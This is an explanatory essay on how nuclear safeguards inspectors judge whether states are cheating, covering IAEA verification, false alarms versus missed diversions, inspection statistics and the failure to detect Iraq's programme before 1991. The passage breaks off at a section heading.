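# How arms control judges concealed intentions, and how it errs in both directions

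## What can be checked when the question is what someone intends?

In arms control, states agree to limit or give up certain weapons. A state can break such an agreement in secret, so most serious agreements include verification, which means checking by inspection, measurement and other information whether a party keeps to what it has agreed or declared. The system for nuclear weapons is among the oldest and most elaborate. Two well-known failures associated with it both concerned Iraq. Inspectors there before 1991 missed a large nuclear weapons programme. In 2002 intelligence agencies in the United States and elsewhere asserted that Iraq had weapons programmes, which by then no longer existed, and a war followed.

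In each case, a government made a claim and outsiders had to decide whether to believe it. They had to judge physical things, such as buildings, machines and uranium, but also what the government intended to do, which no instrument measures.

### The treaty and the Agency

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. Under the treaty, a state that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 counts as a nuclear-weapon state. Five members qualify: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All other members join as states without nuclear weapons, and nearly every country has done so. According to an analysis for Harvard's Belfer Center, South Sudan was the only state outside the nuclear-armed group that had not joined.

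The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) sets out what these states agree to. Under Article II they undertake not to make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek help in making them. Under Article III they accept outside checks on their nuclear material. Article IV confirms their "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, so a state may lawfully own much of the equipment that a weapons programme would need.

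The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, carries out the checks. Its system for checking that nuclear material stays in peaceful use is called safeguards. The IAEA describes itself as an independent technical organisation within the UN family, not a political actor or a nuclear police force. It reports to a Board of Governors made up of member states, and those governments decide what to do about a violation. According to the Belfer Center analysis, the annual safeguards budget is a little over 3 percent of what New York City spends on its police.

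A state without nuclear weapons signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the Agency. The agreement covers all the uranium, plutonium and other nuclear material in all the state's peaceful nuclear activities, and its sole purpose is to verify that none of it goes into nuclear explosives. The state reports what material it has and where, the Agency reviews the design of each plant, and the plant keeps operating records. Inspectors then visit. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Nuclear Safeguards* also lists material accountancy, which tracks how much uranium and plutonium came in, how much went out and how much should be left, much as an auditor compares a firm's ledger with the stock in its warehouse.

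The states that negotiated this system did not want it to be too intrusive. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching slides, quotes the model text for these agreements, which limits inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards and gives the inspected state a say in who the inspectors are.

Inspectors distinguish between declared material and activities, which a state has reported to them, and undeclared ones, which it has kept from them. In August 2005, during a dispute over Iran's nuclear programme, the Agency's then Director General told reporters that all of Iran's declared material was under verification (ElBaradei, 2005, *Press Statement on Activities in Iran*). He could not say that Iran had no undeclared material or activities, so for the country as a whole "the jury is still out". An auditor faces the same limit, since checking a firm's ledger against its warehouse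 won't reveal a second warehouse that the firm never mentioned.

Rockwood's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* describes how, after a 2013 report by the Director General, some member states challenged the Agency's authority to verify the absence of undeclared nuclear material under a comprehensive safeguards agreement alone. A further agreement, the Additional Protocol, gives the Agency more information and wider access in the states that accept it.

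### Material, activities and intentions

Anyone assessing a nuclear programme can ask what the state has, what it is doing, and what it intends to do. Material and equipment are the easiest to check, because inspectors can weigh and sample uranium, count machines and seal containers. Together with what the state's scientists know, material and equipment make up its capability, or what it could do. Activities take more interpretation, but they leave records and traces, and inspectors can monitor them with cameras. An intention is what a party has decided or is disposed to do, now or when conditions change.

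Knowing what equipment a country has doesn't settle what it intends to do with it, as uranium enrichment shows. In natural uranium, only about one atom in 140 is uranium-235, the kind that readily sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent uranium-235, while weapons designers prefer about 90 percent. Plants commonly enrich uranium in gas form, using centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the lighter atoms from the heavier. The same centrifuges can make either product, depending on how the operators connect them and how many times the gas passes through.

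Reactor fuel is also closer to bomb material than the percentages suggest. Natural uranium has about one atom of uranium-235 for every 139 others. To reach 4 percent, a plant has to remove about 115 of those 139. Going on to 90 percent means removing most of the remaining 24. This is a simplification, since real plants lose some uranium-235 along the way, but a state that has made reactor fuel has already done most of the sorting for a bomb. Acton (2009) notes in *The Problem with Nuclear Mind Reading* that almost all nuclear technology in use is "dual use" in this sense.

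A working enrichment plant and a store of 4 percent uranium are what an inspector would expect to find in a state with a fuel programme. A state that had secretly decided to build a bomb could also have them, as could one that had decided nothing but wanted the option. Inspecting the plant and the uranium cannot distinguish these three states, which differ in what they would do next year or in a war.

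Higher enrichment narrows the range of likely purposes but doesn't establish which one a state has in mind. In October 2025 Rafael Grossi, the present Director General, said that Iran held roughly 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Iran International's *IAEA chief says Iran uranium enough for ten bombs* (2025) reports that he thought this was enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, but stressed in the same interview that there was no sign of Iran seeking one. In a March 2026 interview for FRONTLINE's *Rafael Grossi* (2026), he said that Iran had built up the stockpile "without any justifiable reason". That remark is about material, but it also bears on purpose. If no civil use accounts for a stock, it probably has some other use, though that might be bargaining or insurance rather than a bomb.

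In the same interview, Grossi described activity that the Agency could see but whose purpose it could not determine. After the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the Agency noticed work at the damaged sites. Without inspectors there, he said, it could not tell whether Iran was rebuilding or merely protecting what was left. Asked whether Iran was trying to restore a weapons programme at some other site, he answered, "until I inspect, I cannot say."

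Access would have settled a good part of that, since a visitor can tell a repaired centrifuge hall from a reinforced roof. It would not have settled whether Iran's leaders wanted a bomb. In an interview with Newsweek (2006), ElBaradei complained that people "confuse knowledge, industrial capacity and intention". He said Iran had the knowledge to enrich, but inspectors had not seen it turned into industrial capacity. He also said the Agency "cannot get into reading intentions" and was not equipped to do so, and that "intentions can change overnight". He left open whether Iran was seeking a weapon or hedging.

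ElBaradei was not neutral in that argument. He wanted negotiations with Iran, and the Belfer Center analysis faults him for refusing to report Iran's violations as non-compliance. But the disclaimer does not depend on his politics. Grossi, who has been far more openly worried about Iran, makes much the same distinction. In remarks carried by Nuclear Engineering International, he said that the Agency's job is to provide facts and that interpreting them is up to state leaders.

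His point about intentions changing overnight matters in practice. Plutonium, the other main bomb material, is chemically separated from used reactor fuel. According to the Belfer Center analysis, a state with separated plutonium in store could remove it from safeguards in the time it takes to move a container. Even if inspectors correctly verified every gram one day, that would give very little protection against a decision to divert it the next.

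Should anyone try to judge intentions, then? Acton thinks the emphasis on them does harm. The Agency as an institution attaches importance to a state's intentions, he argues, although its investigators do not and cannot assess them, and so debates about enforcement sink into unresolvable quarrels over ambiguous activities. Decisive action becomes less likely and the whole regime loses credibility. The Iran case gives him some support, since the Board took until the end of 2005 to make a finding of non-compliance that, on the Belfer Center's account, had been obvious for over three years. (The same account blames the delay mainly on the wish to keep negotiations alive, which is a somewhat different fault.)

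Looking only at acts can miss the intentions of a state that follows the rules while it waits. Israel bombed an undeclared Syrian reactor in 2007 without first reporting it to the Agency. According to the Belfer Center analysis, one worry was that due process would end in "safeguarded proliferation", in which Syria would declare the reactor, run it under inspection, and build up the means to break out later. Syria would then pass every inspection, and the danger would lie entirely in its intentions. Governments that fear such an outcome will judge intentions whether or not the Agency does, inferring them from the state's capability, its activities, and whether it has lied before.

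### Two ways to be wrong

This kind of inference can fail in two directions. A missed violation means clearing a party that is cheating, and a false accusation means judging a party to be cheating when it is not.

| | The party is cheating | The party is keeping to the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **The judge clears it** | Missed violation | Correct clearance |
| **The judge finds it cheating** | Correct finding | False accusation |

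Iraq before 1991 belongs in the top left cell and Iraq in 2002 in the bottom right.

Inspectors often answer that they don't know, which the table leaves out. In June 2025 Grossi told Sky News that the Agency "could not affirm" any systematic effort in Iran to make a nuclear weapon. Ukrainian News' *IAEA does not believe Iran was trying to build nuclear weapons* wrongly presented this as a clearance in its headline. UN News' *Lack of cooperation from Iran hampers nuclear checks, says atomic energy watchdog* (2025) records Grossi warning that same month that Iran's failure to cooperate fully prevented independent verification. An inspector can stay undecided for years, but this is harder for a government, because doing nothing has the same effect as clearing the suspected party, and bombing it has the same effect as finding it guilty.

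### How evidence should move a judgement

A judge needs two quantities to work out how much a piece of evidence should change their estimate that a party is cheating. The prior probability is how likely the judge thought cheating was before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the party is cheating than if it is not. The judge converts the prior probability to odds and multiplies by the likelihood ratio to get the new odds of cheating.

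Suppose a state refuses to let inspectors into a building, and suppose (the numbers are invented) that eight in ten cheating states would refuse and two in ten honest ones would. A refusal is then four times as likely from a cheating state as from an honest one, which gives a likelihood ratio of four. A judge who first put the chance of cheating at one in ten had odds of 1 to 9, which become 4 to 9, or about 31 percent. A judge who started at one in a hundred ends up at about 4 percent. Both have reasoned correctly from the same refusal, but they disagree because they started with different beliefs, so arguing about the refusal will not bring them to agreement.

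The likelihood ratio also makes the problem with enrichment more precise. A plant enriching uranium to 4 percent is about as likely to turn up in an honest state with a fuel programme as in a cheating one. If the state is known to have such a programme, the ratio is therefore close to one, and finding the plant should barely change anyone's estimate that the state is cheating. A store of uranium enriched to 60 percent has a higher ratio when the alternative to a bomb programme is an honest fuel programme, because few of those would produce it. The ratio may again be close to one when the alternative is a state that is only hedging.

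People easily misjudge these ratios. They can read too much guilt into a refusal to cooperate, because innocent states may refuse too. According to the Belfer Center analysis, some states with nothing to hide may be reluctant to cooperate because they suspect the Agency of being under Western influence. The more such states there are, the less a refusal shows. People can also read too much innocence into a clean inspection. If a state cheats only at undeclared sites, its declared sites will look as tidy as an honest state's, so a good report on them is hardly evidence of honesty.

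The same reasoning applies to decisions outside arms control, such as whether to give a claimant a share of power or resources. A claimant is a group or agent that asks for such a share and declares the values it would serve with it, such as a movement seeking a place in a governing coalition or a community asking for land and the right to run it. It may declare aims that everyone else can accept while holding others, perhaps waiting to act on them until it is strong enough. A judge who believes the declaration may include a claimant that will use its share against the rest, which corresponds to a missed violation, while a judge who distrusts it may exclude a sincere claimant, which corresponds to a false accusation. Money and votes are at least as dual-use as centrifuges, and usually no treaty obliges the claimant to allow inspections.

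## How do inspectors set the odds of a missed diversion and of a false alarm?

Inspectors check declared nuclear material for diversion, in which a state takes material out of peaceful use for a weapon or an unexplained purpose. They know roughly how accurate their scales and laboratory analyses are, so they can calculate how often a test would miss a loss of a given size and how often it would indicate a loss that never happened. In most other settings, a judge who reasons with likelihood ratios has to guess at them.

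### The goals of 1977

The model text for safeguards agreements defines the aim as the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. To plan a visit, an inspector needs to know how much is significant and how soon is timely. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, describes how a group of technical advisers to the Agency spent several years putting numbers to these terms. In 1977 they proposed values for four detection goals: a significant quantity, a detection time, a detection probability and a false-alarm probability. They offered the values as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements, and the Agency accepted them as such.

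A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making one nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It allows for losses in processing. Detection time originally meant the longest acceptable delay between a diversion and its discovery. The Agency tied it to conversion time, the time a well-prepared state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb.

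| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Traditional detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Unused uranium enriched to 20 percent or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

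The quantities and conversion times come from the IAEA's 2022 glossary, and the detection goals from the older edition that Cochran quotes. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent contains about 240 kilograms of uranium-235, nearly ten significant quantities, which fits Grossi's estimate of ten weapons.

Cochran thinks several of these numbers are too lenient. Like an earlier report by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, he argues that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times smaller. The group estimated that a state with modest technical skill could get a one-kiloton explosion from 3 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium, and a highly skilled one from 1 kilogram. Cochran accepts the estimate of 7 to 10 days for shaping metal into bomb parts, because by his reckoning Los Alamos made the last uranium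 parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But a one-month detection goal is then too slow to catch the work in progress, and even a month would be far too little time for diplomats to stop it. In practice, inspectors came less often than the goals implied because the Agency was short of resources and member states resisted.

The 2022 glossary keeps the significant quantity but defines detection time more loosely, as an estimate of the time available to detect a step toward a bomb. Planners now use it to decide how often to inspect. According to Bytchkov and Carlson's *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*, inspectors once worked from common criteria built around detecting the loss of one significant quantity from any facility. The Agency has since replaced those criteria with a separate approach for each state.

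Planners no longer use a single target for the probability of detecting a diversion. They commonly choose among low, medium and high levels of checking, which correspond to a 20, 50 or 90 percent chance of detection. They generally set the false-alarm probability low, for example at 1 percent, to limit how many discrepancies inspectors have to investigate.

### Missing or mismeasured?

Inspectors can check a store of fuel assemblies by counting them. If the books list 200 assemblies and the racks hold 199, something is wrong. They can't count material that a plant handles in bulk, as powder, liquid or gas. According to *Unsafeguardable*, a paper on uranium enrichment and reprocessing, bulk-handling plants are the most demanding facilities for the Agency to safeguard.

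About once a year the operator of such a plant measures everything on hand and compares the result with the books. The difference is the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kilograms of plutonium, takes in 7,000, ships out 6,900 and measures 350 at the end. It should have 400, so 50 kilograms are unaccounted for. That is enough for six bombs by the Agency's measure, but there may have been no diversion.

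Every weighing and every analysis is slightly off, and the errors add up. The standard deviation measures the typical size of the combined error. If nothing is missing, about two-thirds of results will fall within one standard deviation of zero and about 95 percent within two. The IAEA expects this error to be about 1 percent at a plant that reprocesses used fuel to extract plutonium and 0.2 percent at an enrichment plant. At a reprocessing plant that handles 7,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, 1 percent is 70 kilograms, so a measured shortfall of 50 kilograms would be ordinary even if nothing were missing.

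Inspectors use a hypothesis test to decide how large a shortfall must be before it counts as evidence. They assume that nothing is missing and set a threshold in advance, above which they will reject that assumption. Suppose they accept a false alarm in 5 percent of tests. If errors follow a bell curve, the apparent shortfall at an honest plant will exceed 1.645 standard deviations 5 percent of the time, so they set the threshold there, at about 115 kilograms.

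A real loss shifts the curve upwards by the amount taken. For the test to detect the loss 95 percent of the time, the centre of the shifted curve must be another 1.645 standard deviations above the threshold. The smallest loss that satisfies both conditions is therefore 1.645 + 1.645 = 3.29 standard deviations. At this plant that is about 230 kilograms, or about 29 significant quantities.

If inspectors consider a 5 percent false alarm rate too high, they can raise the threshold, but they will then miss more real losses. The table shows this effect at the same plant when 230 kilograms are missing.

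| Threshold for an alarm | Chance of an alarm if nothing is missing | Chance of missing a 230 kg loss |
|---|---|---|
| 68 kg | 17% | 1% |
| 115 kg | 5% | 5% |
| 163 kg | 1% | 17% |
| 216 kg | 0.1% | 42% |

The rows with a lower chance of a missed diversion have a higher chance of a false alarm. With the same instruments and data, inspectors can choose which error to make less often, but they can't reduce both.

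The test is almost useless for smaller diversions. If a state takes a single significant quantity, 8 kilograms, the curve shifts by little more than a tenth of a standard deviation. With the threshold at 115 kilograms, the chance of an alarm rises from 5 percent to about 6.3 percent. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is then about 1.3, so an alarm should hardly change anyone's estimate of the chance that the state has taken one bomb's worth. For a loss of 230 kilograms the ratio is 19, which makes an alarm strong evidence.

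### Better measurement

Inspectors can reduce both errors at once only by measuring better or collecting more data. Halving the measurement error at this plant would halve the smallest detectable loss, to about 115 kilograms. Detecting a loss of 8 kilograms with the same 5 percent error rates would require a measurement error with a standard deviation of about 2.4 kilograms, or 0.035 percent of what the plant handles in a year, nearly thirty times smaller than the expected 1 percent.

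Another approach is to balance the material accounts more often, for example every month. The plant handles about 583 kilograms a month, so if the error is still 1 percent, a sudden loss of about 19 kilograms becomes detectable. But inspectors then run twelve tests a year, and if the errors are independent from month to month, a 5 percent false-alarm rate in each test gives a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm during the year.

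The errors may not be independent, because a badly calibrated scale can read low every month. Repeating a measurement averages out random error but does not remove a constant bias. A state that takes a little material each month can hide the loss in that bias, and over twelve months the uncertainty builds up again towards the annual figure.

Cochran reaches a similarly bleak conclusion with a rougher calculation. He puts the inventory difference at reprocessing plants at 0.5 to 1 percent of the material handled. A pilot plant processing 80 tonnes of used power-reactor fuel a year would extract about 800 kilograms of plutonium, so its annual difference would be 4 to 8 kilograms, or up to one significant quantity. He concludes that a state could divert that much in a year without detection, and in about a month at a large commercial plant. This slightly overstates the case. If the standard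 deviation at the pilot plant were 8 kilograms, a test with a 5 percent false alarm rate would still detect an 8-kilogram loss about one time in four. That is a real risk for the state, though far below what the advisers of 1977 presumably meant by detection.

A shortfall above the threshold may come from a clerical mistake or badly measured scrap, so inspectors check the records, remeasure the material and ask the operator to explain. They also look at trends over several years. This follow-up keeps a false alarm from leading to a false accusation, but it also gives a cheating state more time. Plants write off some material as waste, and the expected error for a separate waste store is 25 percent. An operator can overstate this waste beforehand so that a suspicious shortfall looks normal, unless inspectors check the waste too.

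### How many containers to open

A state that takes material could hope that measurement error will cover the loss, as described so far, or it could keep listing the material in its records. A can listed as holding plutonium oxide might be empty or hold something else. The plant's own balance would then show no shortfall, and an inspector would find the false entry only by measuring that can.

Inspectors can't usually measure every container, so they pick some at random. The IAEA gives a formula for how many they need:

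n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

Here N is the number of containers, d is the number the state would have to falsify, and β is the chance of a miss that inspectors will accept. If inspectors check a fraction f of the containers, each falsified one escapes detection with probability 1 − f, and all d escape with a probability of about (1 − f)^d. Setting that equal to β and solving for f gives the formula.

In a store of 1,000 cans, each holding 0.8 kilograms of plutonium, a state that wants 8 kilograms has to empty ten. If inspectors accept a 10 percent chance of a miss, then β is 0.1, β^(1/10) is about 0.794, and n is about 206, so they need to open roughly a fifth of the cans. A 50 percent chance of detection requires only 67 cans and a 20 percent chance requires 23, which is part of the appeal of the lower levels.

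The number of cans inspectors must open depends heavily on how the state cheats. If each can held the full 8 kilograms, the state would need to empty only one, and inspectors would have to open 900 of the 1,000 to have a 90 percent chance of finding it. If the state took a tenth of the contents from each of 100 of the smaller cans, a sample of 23 would probably include at least one of them, but inspectors would need an instrument precise enough to detect that a can was a tenth short. Agency sampling plans therefore combine quick checks on many items, to find empty ones, with precise measurements on a few.

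The formula holds only if inspectors recognise a falsified can whenever they pick one. If they recognised only nine in ten, the same 206 cans would give a detection probability of about 87 percent instead of 90. Inspectors must also choose the cans at random, because a state that knew which ones they would open could falsify the others.

False alarms are less of a problem in this kind of check, because an empty can that should be full is hard to explain away, and a seal either shows tampering or it doesn't. With such yes-or-no tests, inspectors can catch more cheating without accusing more honest states, mostly by spending more of their own time. When they have to measure a can precisely to tell whether it has been partly emptied, they again need a statistical threshold, which produces false alarms.

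### When cheating stops being worth it

Whether a given chance of detection would deter a state from diverting material depends on what the state stands to gain and lose. In 1962, Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, analysed arms inspection as a game between inspector and inspected. Michael Maschler developed the idea later that decade, and Rudolf Avenhaus and his colleagues applied such games to nuclear safeguards.

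In the simplest version, a state gains b if it cheats and escapes notice, loses c if inspectors catch it, and gets zero if it keeps the agreement. When the detection probability is p, cheating brings it an average of

(1 − p)b − pc

A state expects to lose by cheating, and so does better by being honest, when the chance of detection, p, is greater than b/(b + c), where b is the gain from cheating and c is the penalty. If the penalty equals the gain, inspectors need a better than 50 percent chance of detection. If it is four times the gain, they need a chance above 20 percent. A state that values a bomb at nine times the penalty will not be deterred by a chance of detection below 90 percent.

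The inspectors' best plan depends in turn on what the state does. If they were certain it was honest, they would save the cost of a visit, but a state that knew they would stay away might cheat. Neither side can settle on a predictable plan, which is one reason to make inspections random. Maschler showed that the inspector can gain by committing openly to a strategy. If a state knows the chance of detection is above the threshold, but not when or where the inspectors will look, it has no reason to cheat.

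This simple game has no false alarms in it. Suppose governments punished every alarm as if it were proof, and call the false-alarm probability α. An honest state would then expect to lose αc, and honesty would be the better choice only if

(1 − p)b < (p − α)c

Deterrence now depends on the gap between the two probabilities. In the example of 8 kilograms taken from the large reprocessing plant, the chance of an alarm was about 6.3 percent if the state cheated (p) and 5 percent if it was honest (α). A penalty about 15 times the gain would deter the diversion if honest states were never punished. If every alarm brought punishment, the penalty would have to be more than 70 times the gain, because an honest state would run nearly the same risk as a cheating one.

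Nobody has good values for b and c. A frightened government may value a bomb enormously, and its rivals can only guess how much. The IAEA calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable", while expecting it to rise with the ability to detect. Inspectors also control only p. The size of the penalty is up to governments, and the long delay over Iran's non-compliance gave other states little reason to expect a quick one. (How much a missed violation and a false accusation cost everyone else is a separate matter, which bears on how much suspicion should justify action.)

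### Material that nobody declared

All these calculations start from a list that the state supplies. N is the number of containers it has declared, and the material unaccounted for is a gap in its own operators' accounts, so neither figure reflects undeclared material. According to 2004 lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, traditional safeguards were designed to detect only one of several routes to a bomb, diversion from declared facilities. Bytchkov and Carlson similarly describe the older system as essentially a check on whether a state's reports were accurate. Checking whether the reports were complete became a major aim only later. It relies on a broader analysis of information about the state, and its results are qualitative.

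A high detection probability at declared plants can therefore be misleading. Suppose inspectors would catch 90 percent of diversions there but would never find a secret plant. If half of all cheating states chose the secret route, inspectors would catch only 45 percent of cheaters, and if nine in ten chose it, they would catch 9 percent. Weighing material at declared plants cannot reveal what share of cheaters choose the secret route. Better accounting may increase that share, because a state that expects accurate measurement at its declared plants has more reason to build elsewhere, as Iraq did before 1991.

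## Why was Iraq's nuclear weapons programme missed before 1991?

Iraq ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and its safeguards agreement with the IAEA came into force in February 1972. Its declared reactors and fuel were at the Tuwaitha research centre, near Baghdad. According to Fischer's *History of the IAEA*, by 1990 the Agency was safeguarding a small research reactor there that the Soviet Union had supplied in the 1960s, the highly enriched uranium that fuelled it, another stock of highly enriched fuel from France, and some less sensitive uranium. The French fuel was for a larger reactor, which Israeli aircraft had destroyed in June 1981 before it ever ran. Iraq had no nuclear power stations and was not building any.

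Inspectors visited twice a year. The Agency based the number of visits on the amount of material at each reactor, and each of the two reactors held less than a significant quantity, although together they held more. Some or all of the fuel was also radioactive from use, which made it harder to handle. Fischer thinks that counting by reactor made no political sense, because a government in a hurry to build a bomb would use all the material it had, wherever it was kept. He believes the Agency would have sent inspectors at least four times a year if it had counted the total.

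According to *Testimony from a former safeguards inspector*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Soviet and Hungarian nationals had carried out every inspection in Iraq since 1976. They had to give notice and had limited authority. Fischer doubts that more inquisitive inspectors would have learned much more. The reactors and the entrance were at one end of a very large site, and a high earth bank hid much of the rest, where Iraq was doing important parts of its weapons work. Only someone flying low over the centre could have seen the extent of the activity.

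Shortly before the 1991 Gulf War, the Agency still described Iraq's respect for its safeguards as "exemplary", as Hymans (2014) notes in a review of Gudrun Harrer's history of the Iraq inspections. That description was accurate for the declared bomb-grade material, since inspectors accounted for all of it after the war.

### What governments knew

Intelligence agencies were not bound by the inspectors' rules, and they had noticed considerable evidence of the programme. *Early Western Assessments*, a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, reports that by mid-1988 Iraq was trying to buy centrifuge parts and technology in Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands and France. Because Iraq had no power reactors, it had no obvious civil use for an enrichment plant, and analysts concluded that it wanted weapons-grade uranium. By 1989 US intelligence presumed that Iraq was interested in building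 a nuclear explosive.

The same analysts badly underestimated how far Iraq had got. In early 1990 they believed it had no plant for making bomb material and was only beginning to develop centrifuges. In November 1990, three months after the invasion of Kuwait, US intelligence judged that Iraq probably would not have a weapon until the late 1990s. According to the *Case Study* on Iraq by a commission that the US President later appointed, analysts made this estimate because they had not detected a formal, coordinated weapons programme.

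Seeing nothing should have reassured them only to the extent that they were likely to detect such a programme if it existed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they began with even odds that Iraq had one, and had a 30 percent chance of spotting it if it was well hidden. They would then see nothing 70 percent of the time if the programme existed and every time if it didn't, a likelihood ratio of 0.7. Their estimate should have fallen only from 50 percent to about 41 percent. To lower it to 10 percent, they would have needed about a 90 percent chance of spotting such a programme.

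When the bombing of Iraq began on 16 January 1991, the coalition's target list contained two nuclear targets. FAS reports that inspectors eventually identified more than twenty sites in the nuclear programme, sixteen of them "main facilities". It cites no source for these counts, and they may not be directly comparable, since a large research centre could be a single entry on a target list. Even so, the planners missed most of the programme despite their best effort to find it.

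### What inspectors found in 1991

In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat, the Security Council ordered it to give up its weapons programmes and asked the IAEA to deal with the nuclear one. The following month, Iraq agreed to let inspectors enter any site without warning, take samples and copy records.

Earlier that year an Iraqi scientist had defected and claimed that his country was enriching uranium by electromagnetic separation. The claim seemed incredible because the United States had used this method during the Second World War and then dropped it for a more economical one. Iraq's declaration of 18 April, supposedly full and final, mentioned no enrichment programme. In June Iraqi officials refused to let a team of inspectors into the sites the team had chosen, but the inspectors saw workers loading parts of the separation equipment onto lorries. In September another team seized a large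 set of documents, and the Iraqis held the team in a car park for four days when it refused to give them all back.

By the end of October, after seven inspections, the Agency had uncovered three separate enrichment programmes and conclusive evidence of work on a weapon design. Fischer dates the start of the whole effort to about 1981. The Agency's Board had already declared on 18 July that Iraq had violated its safeguards agreement, with only Iraq voting against. It was the first such finding since the Agency began applying safeguards in 1959.

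Inspectors also found a little plutonium that Iraq had secretly separated, about six grams according to Fischer and about five according to FAS. Either amount is less than a thousandth of a significant quantity. Iraqi scientists had separated it in three runs in a laboratory at Tuwaitha, a centre that inspectors had been visiting twice a year.

Even with their new powers, inspectors needed years to piece the programme together. By September 1994 they had made 634 visits to 151 sites.

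### The crash programme

The enrichment plants would have given Iraq bomb material that the Agency did not know about. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also started what became known as the crash programme, a plan to make a single weapon from the highly enriched uranium in its declared reactor fuel. It planned to remove the fuel just after one of the twice-yearly inspections.

Material accounting is meant to catch this kind of diversion, and the next inspection would have caught it. But by then Iraq might have had nearly six months to work with the fuel. Four inspections a year would have cut that to about three months.

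By Hymans's account, the plan had barely progressed beyond the design stage when the war ended, and Iraq never turned the fuel into a weapon. Fischer thinks the plan was implausible. The IAEA concluded that it could have shortened the time Iraq needed to obtain enough material if Iraq had solved the technical problems. The agency also judged that Iraqi officials' account of the plan, if true, would not substantially change its earlier conclusions.

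The Agency learned of the plan to build a bomb only in August 1995, when Iraq disclosed it after the defection of Hussein Kamel, who had supervised its weapons programmes. The delay damaged confidence in inspections more than the plan itself did. Tight restrictions on inspectors could explain what they missed before the war, but from 1991 they could go anywhere and demand any document, and Iraq still hid the plan for four years. According to Hymans, many observers decided that inspectors were useless and that Iraq must be hiding something bigger, although Kamel said that the nuclear work had stopped at the end of the war.

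The inspectors can be defended in part. A plan that officials abandoned so early leaves very little to find. Inspectors who visited just before a diversion of the fuel would also have been right to report that all of it was there.

### How close was Iraq to a bomb?

Fischer reports French and other estimates that the programme had a staff of "many thousands" and would have cost an industrialised country more than $10 billion. The cost figure is not an estimate of what Iraq itself spent.

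Estimates of how near Iraq was to a weapon vary more widely.

| Who made the estimate | When | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Western analysts, according to FAS | Around early 1990 | A weapon was unlikely before 1995 without significant foreign help |
| US intelligence | November 1990 | Iraq would probably not have a weapon until the late 1990s |
| Rolf Ekeus, head of the UN commission for Iraq's other banned weapons | 1991 | Iraq could have had enough material for one device within as little as 12 to 18 months |
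| Weapon designers from the United States, Russia, Britain and France | April 1992 | Iraq had been at least three years from a first crude weapon |

Ekeus estimated when Iraq could have had the material, which it would still have had to turn into a working bomb. The designers, whose view Fischer takes from a press report, estimated when Iraq could have had the bomb itself. Ekeus's estimate was also close to a best case for Iraq, because two unfinished enrichment plants and everything that supplied them would have had to work at full capacity from the first day, with enough electricity and raw material and no breakdowns.

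The *Case Study* quotes a postwar judgement that Iraq had been "much closer to a weapon than virtually anyone expected". The designers' estimate suggests that expectations were less mistaken than this. If Iraq was at least three years from a bomb when the war began, it could not have had one before about 1994, which is close to the earlier forecast of 1995 or later.

The analysts were much more wrong about the programme itself. They didn't know how many sites it had, how many enrichment methods Iraq was trying or how much money was behind it. *Strengthening IAEA Safeguards*, a paper on the lessons of the case, describes the effort as suspected but "grossly underestimated and misunderstood". A roughly correct date would have been little help to a military planner who didn't know where most of the sites were.

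### Did the law stop inspectors from looking?

Safeguards staff commonly believed they had no authority to look for undeclared plants, but the text of the agreements did not support this. The agreements covered all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. When governments negotiated the model text in 1970 and 1971, they rejected a South African proposal to limit safeguards to material the state had reported. The agreements also allowed the Agency to ask for a special inspection anywhere in a country if it thought the state's information was inadequate. If the state refused, the Board could order it to let the inspectors in. Before the Gulf War, the Agency had never used this power to visit an undeclared location.

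The narrower view, that safeguards applied only to what states had declared, took hold anyway. *Transforming IAEA Safeguards Culture* (Findlay, 2021) quotes Rudolf Rometsch, the first head of the Agency's safeguards department, who remembered the 1970 negotiations as creating a dogma, even a taboo. Looking for clandestine activities, Rometsch said, "was out of the question", and the Agency designed its inspections accordingly. When the lawyer Laura Rockwood joined the Agency in 1985, she was surprised to find that even its legal office held this view.

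Findlay suspects that the word "diversion" encouraged this. It came from older American agreements about material that the United States had supplied and feared the buyer would move to a weapons programme. The word does not fit a state that secretly mines and enriches its own uranium, because that state is not moving material away from an approved use.

In *Timeline Iraq*, Baute (2004), who ran the Agency's Iraq office, gives more weight to the limits on inspectors' legal powers. He argues that with the wider powers of the later Additional Protocol, inspectors could have prevented Iraq from doing most of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. This is plausible, because requesting a special inspection implied a serious accusation, while the Protocol lets the Agency ask for wider access more routinely. But the Agency could demand special inspections without the Protocol. It did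 so in North Korea in 1993, under the same kind of agreement Iraq had, after the United States gave it satellite pictures of two suspicious buildings. North Korea refused, and the Board found it in breach. The Agency could therefore have asked Iraq for access in the 1980s, if it had known of a place to ask about and had been willing to make the accusation.

### Habit and missing information

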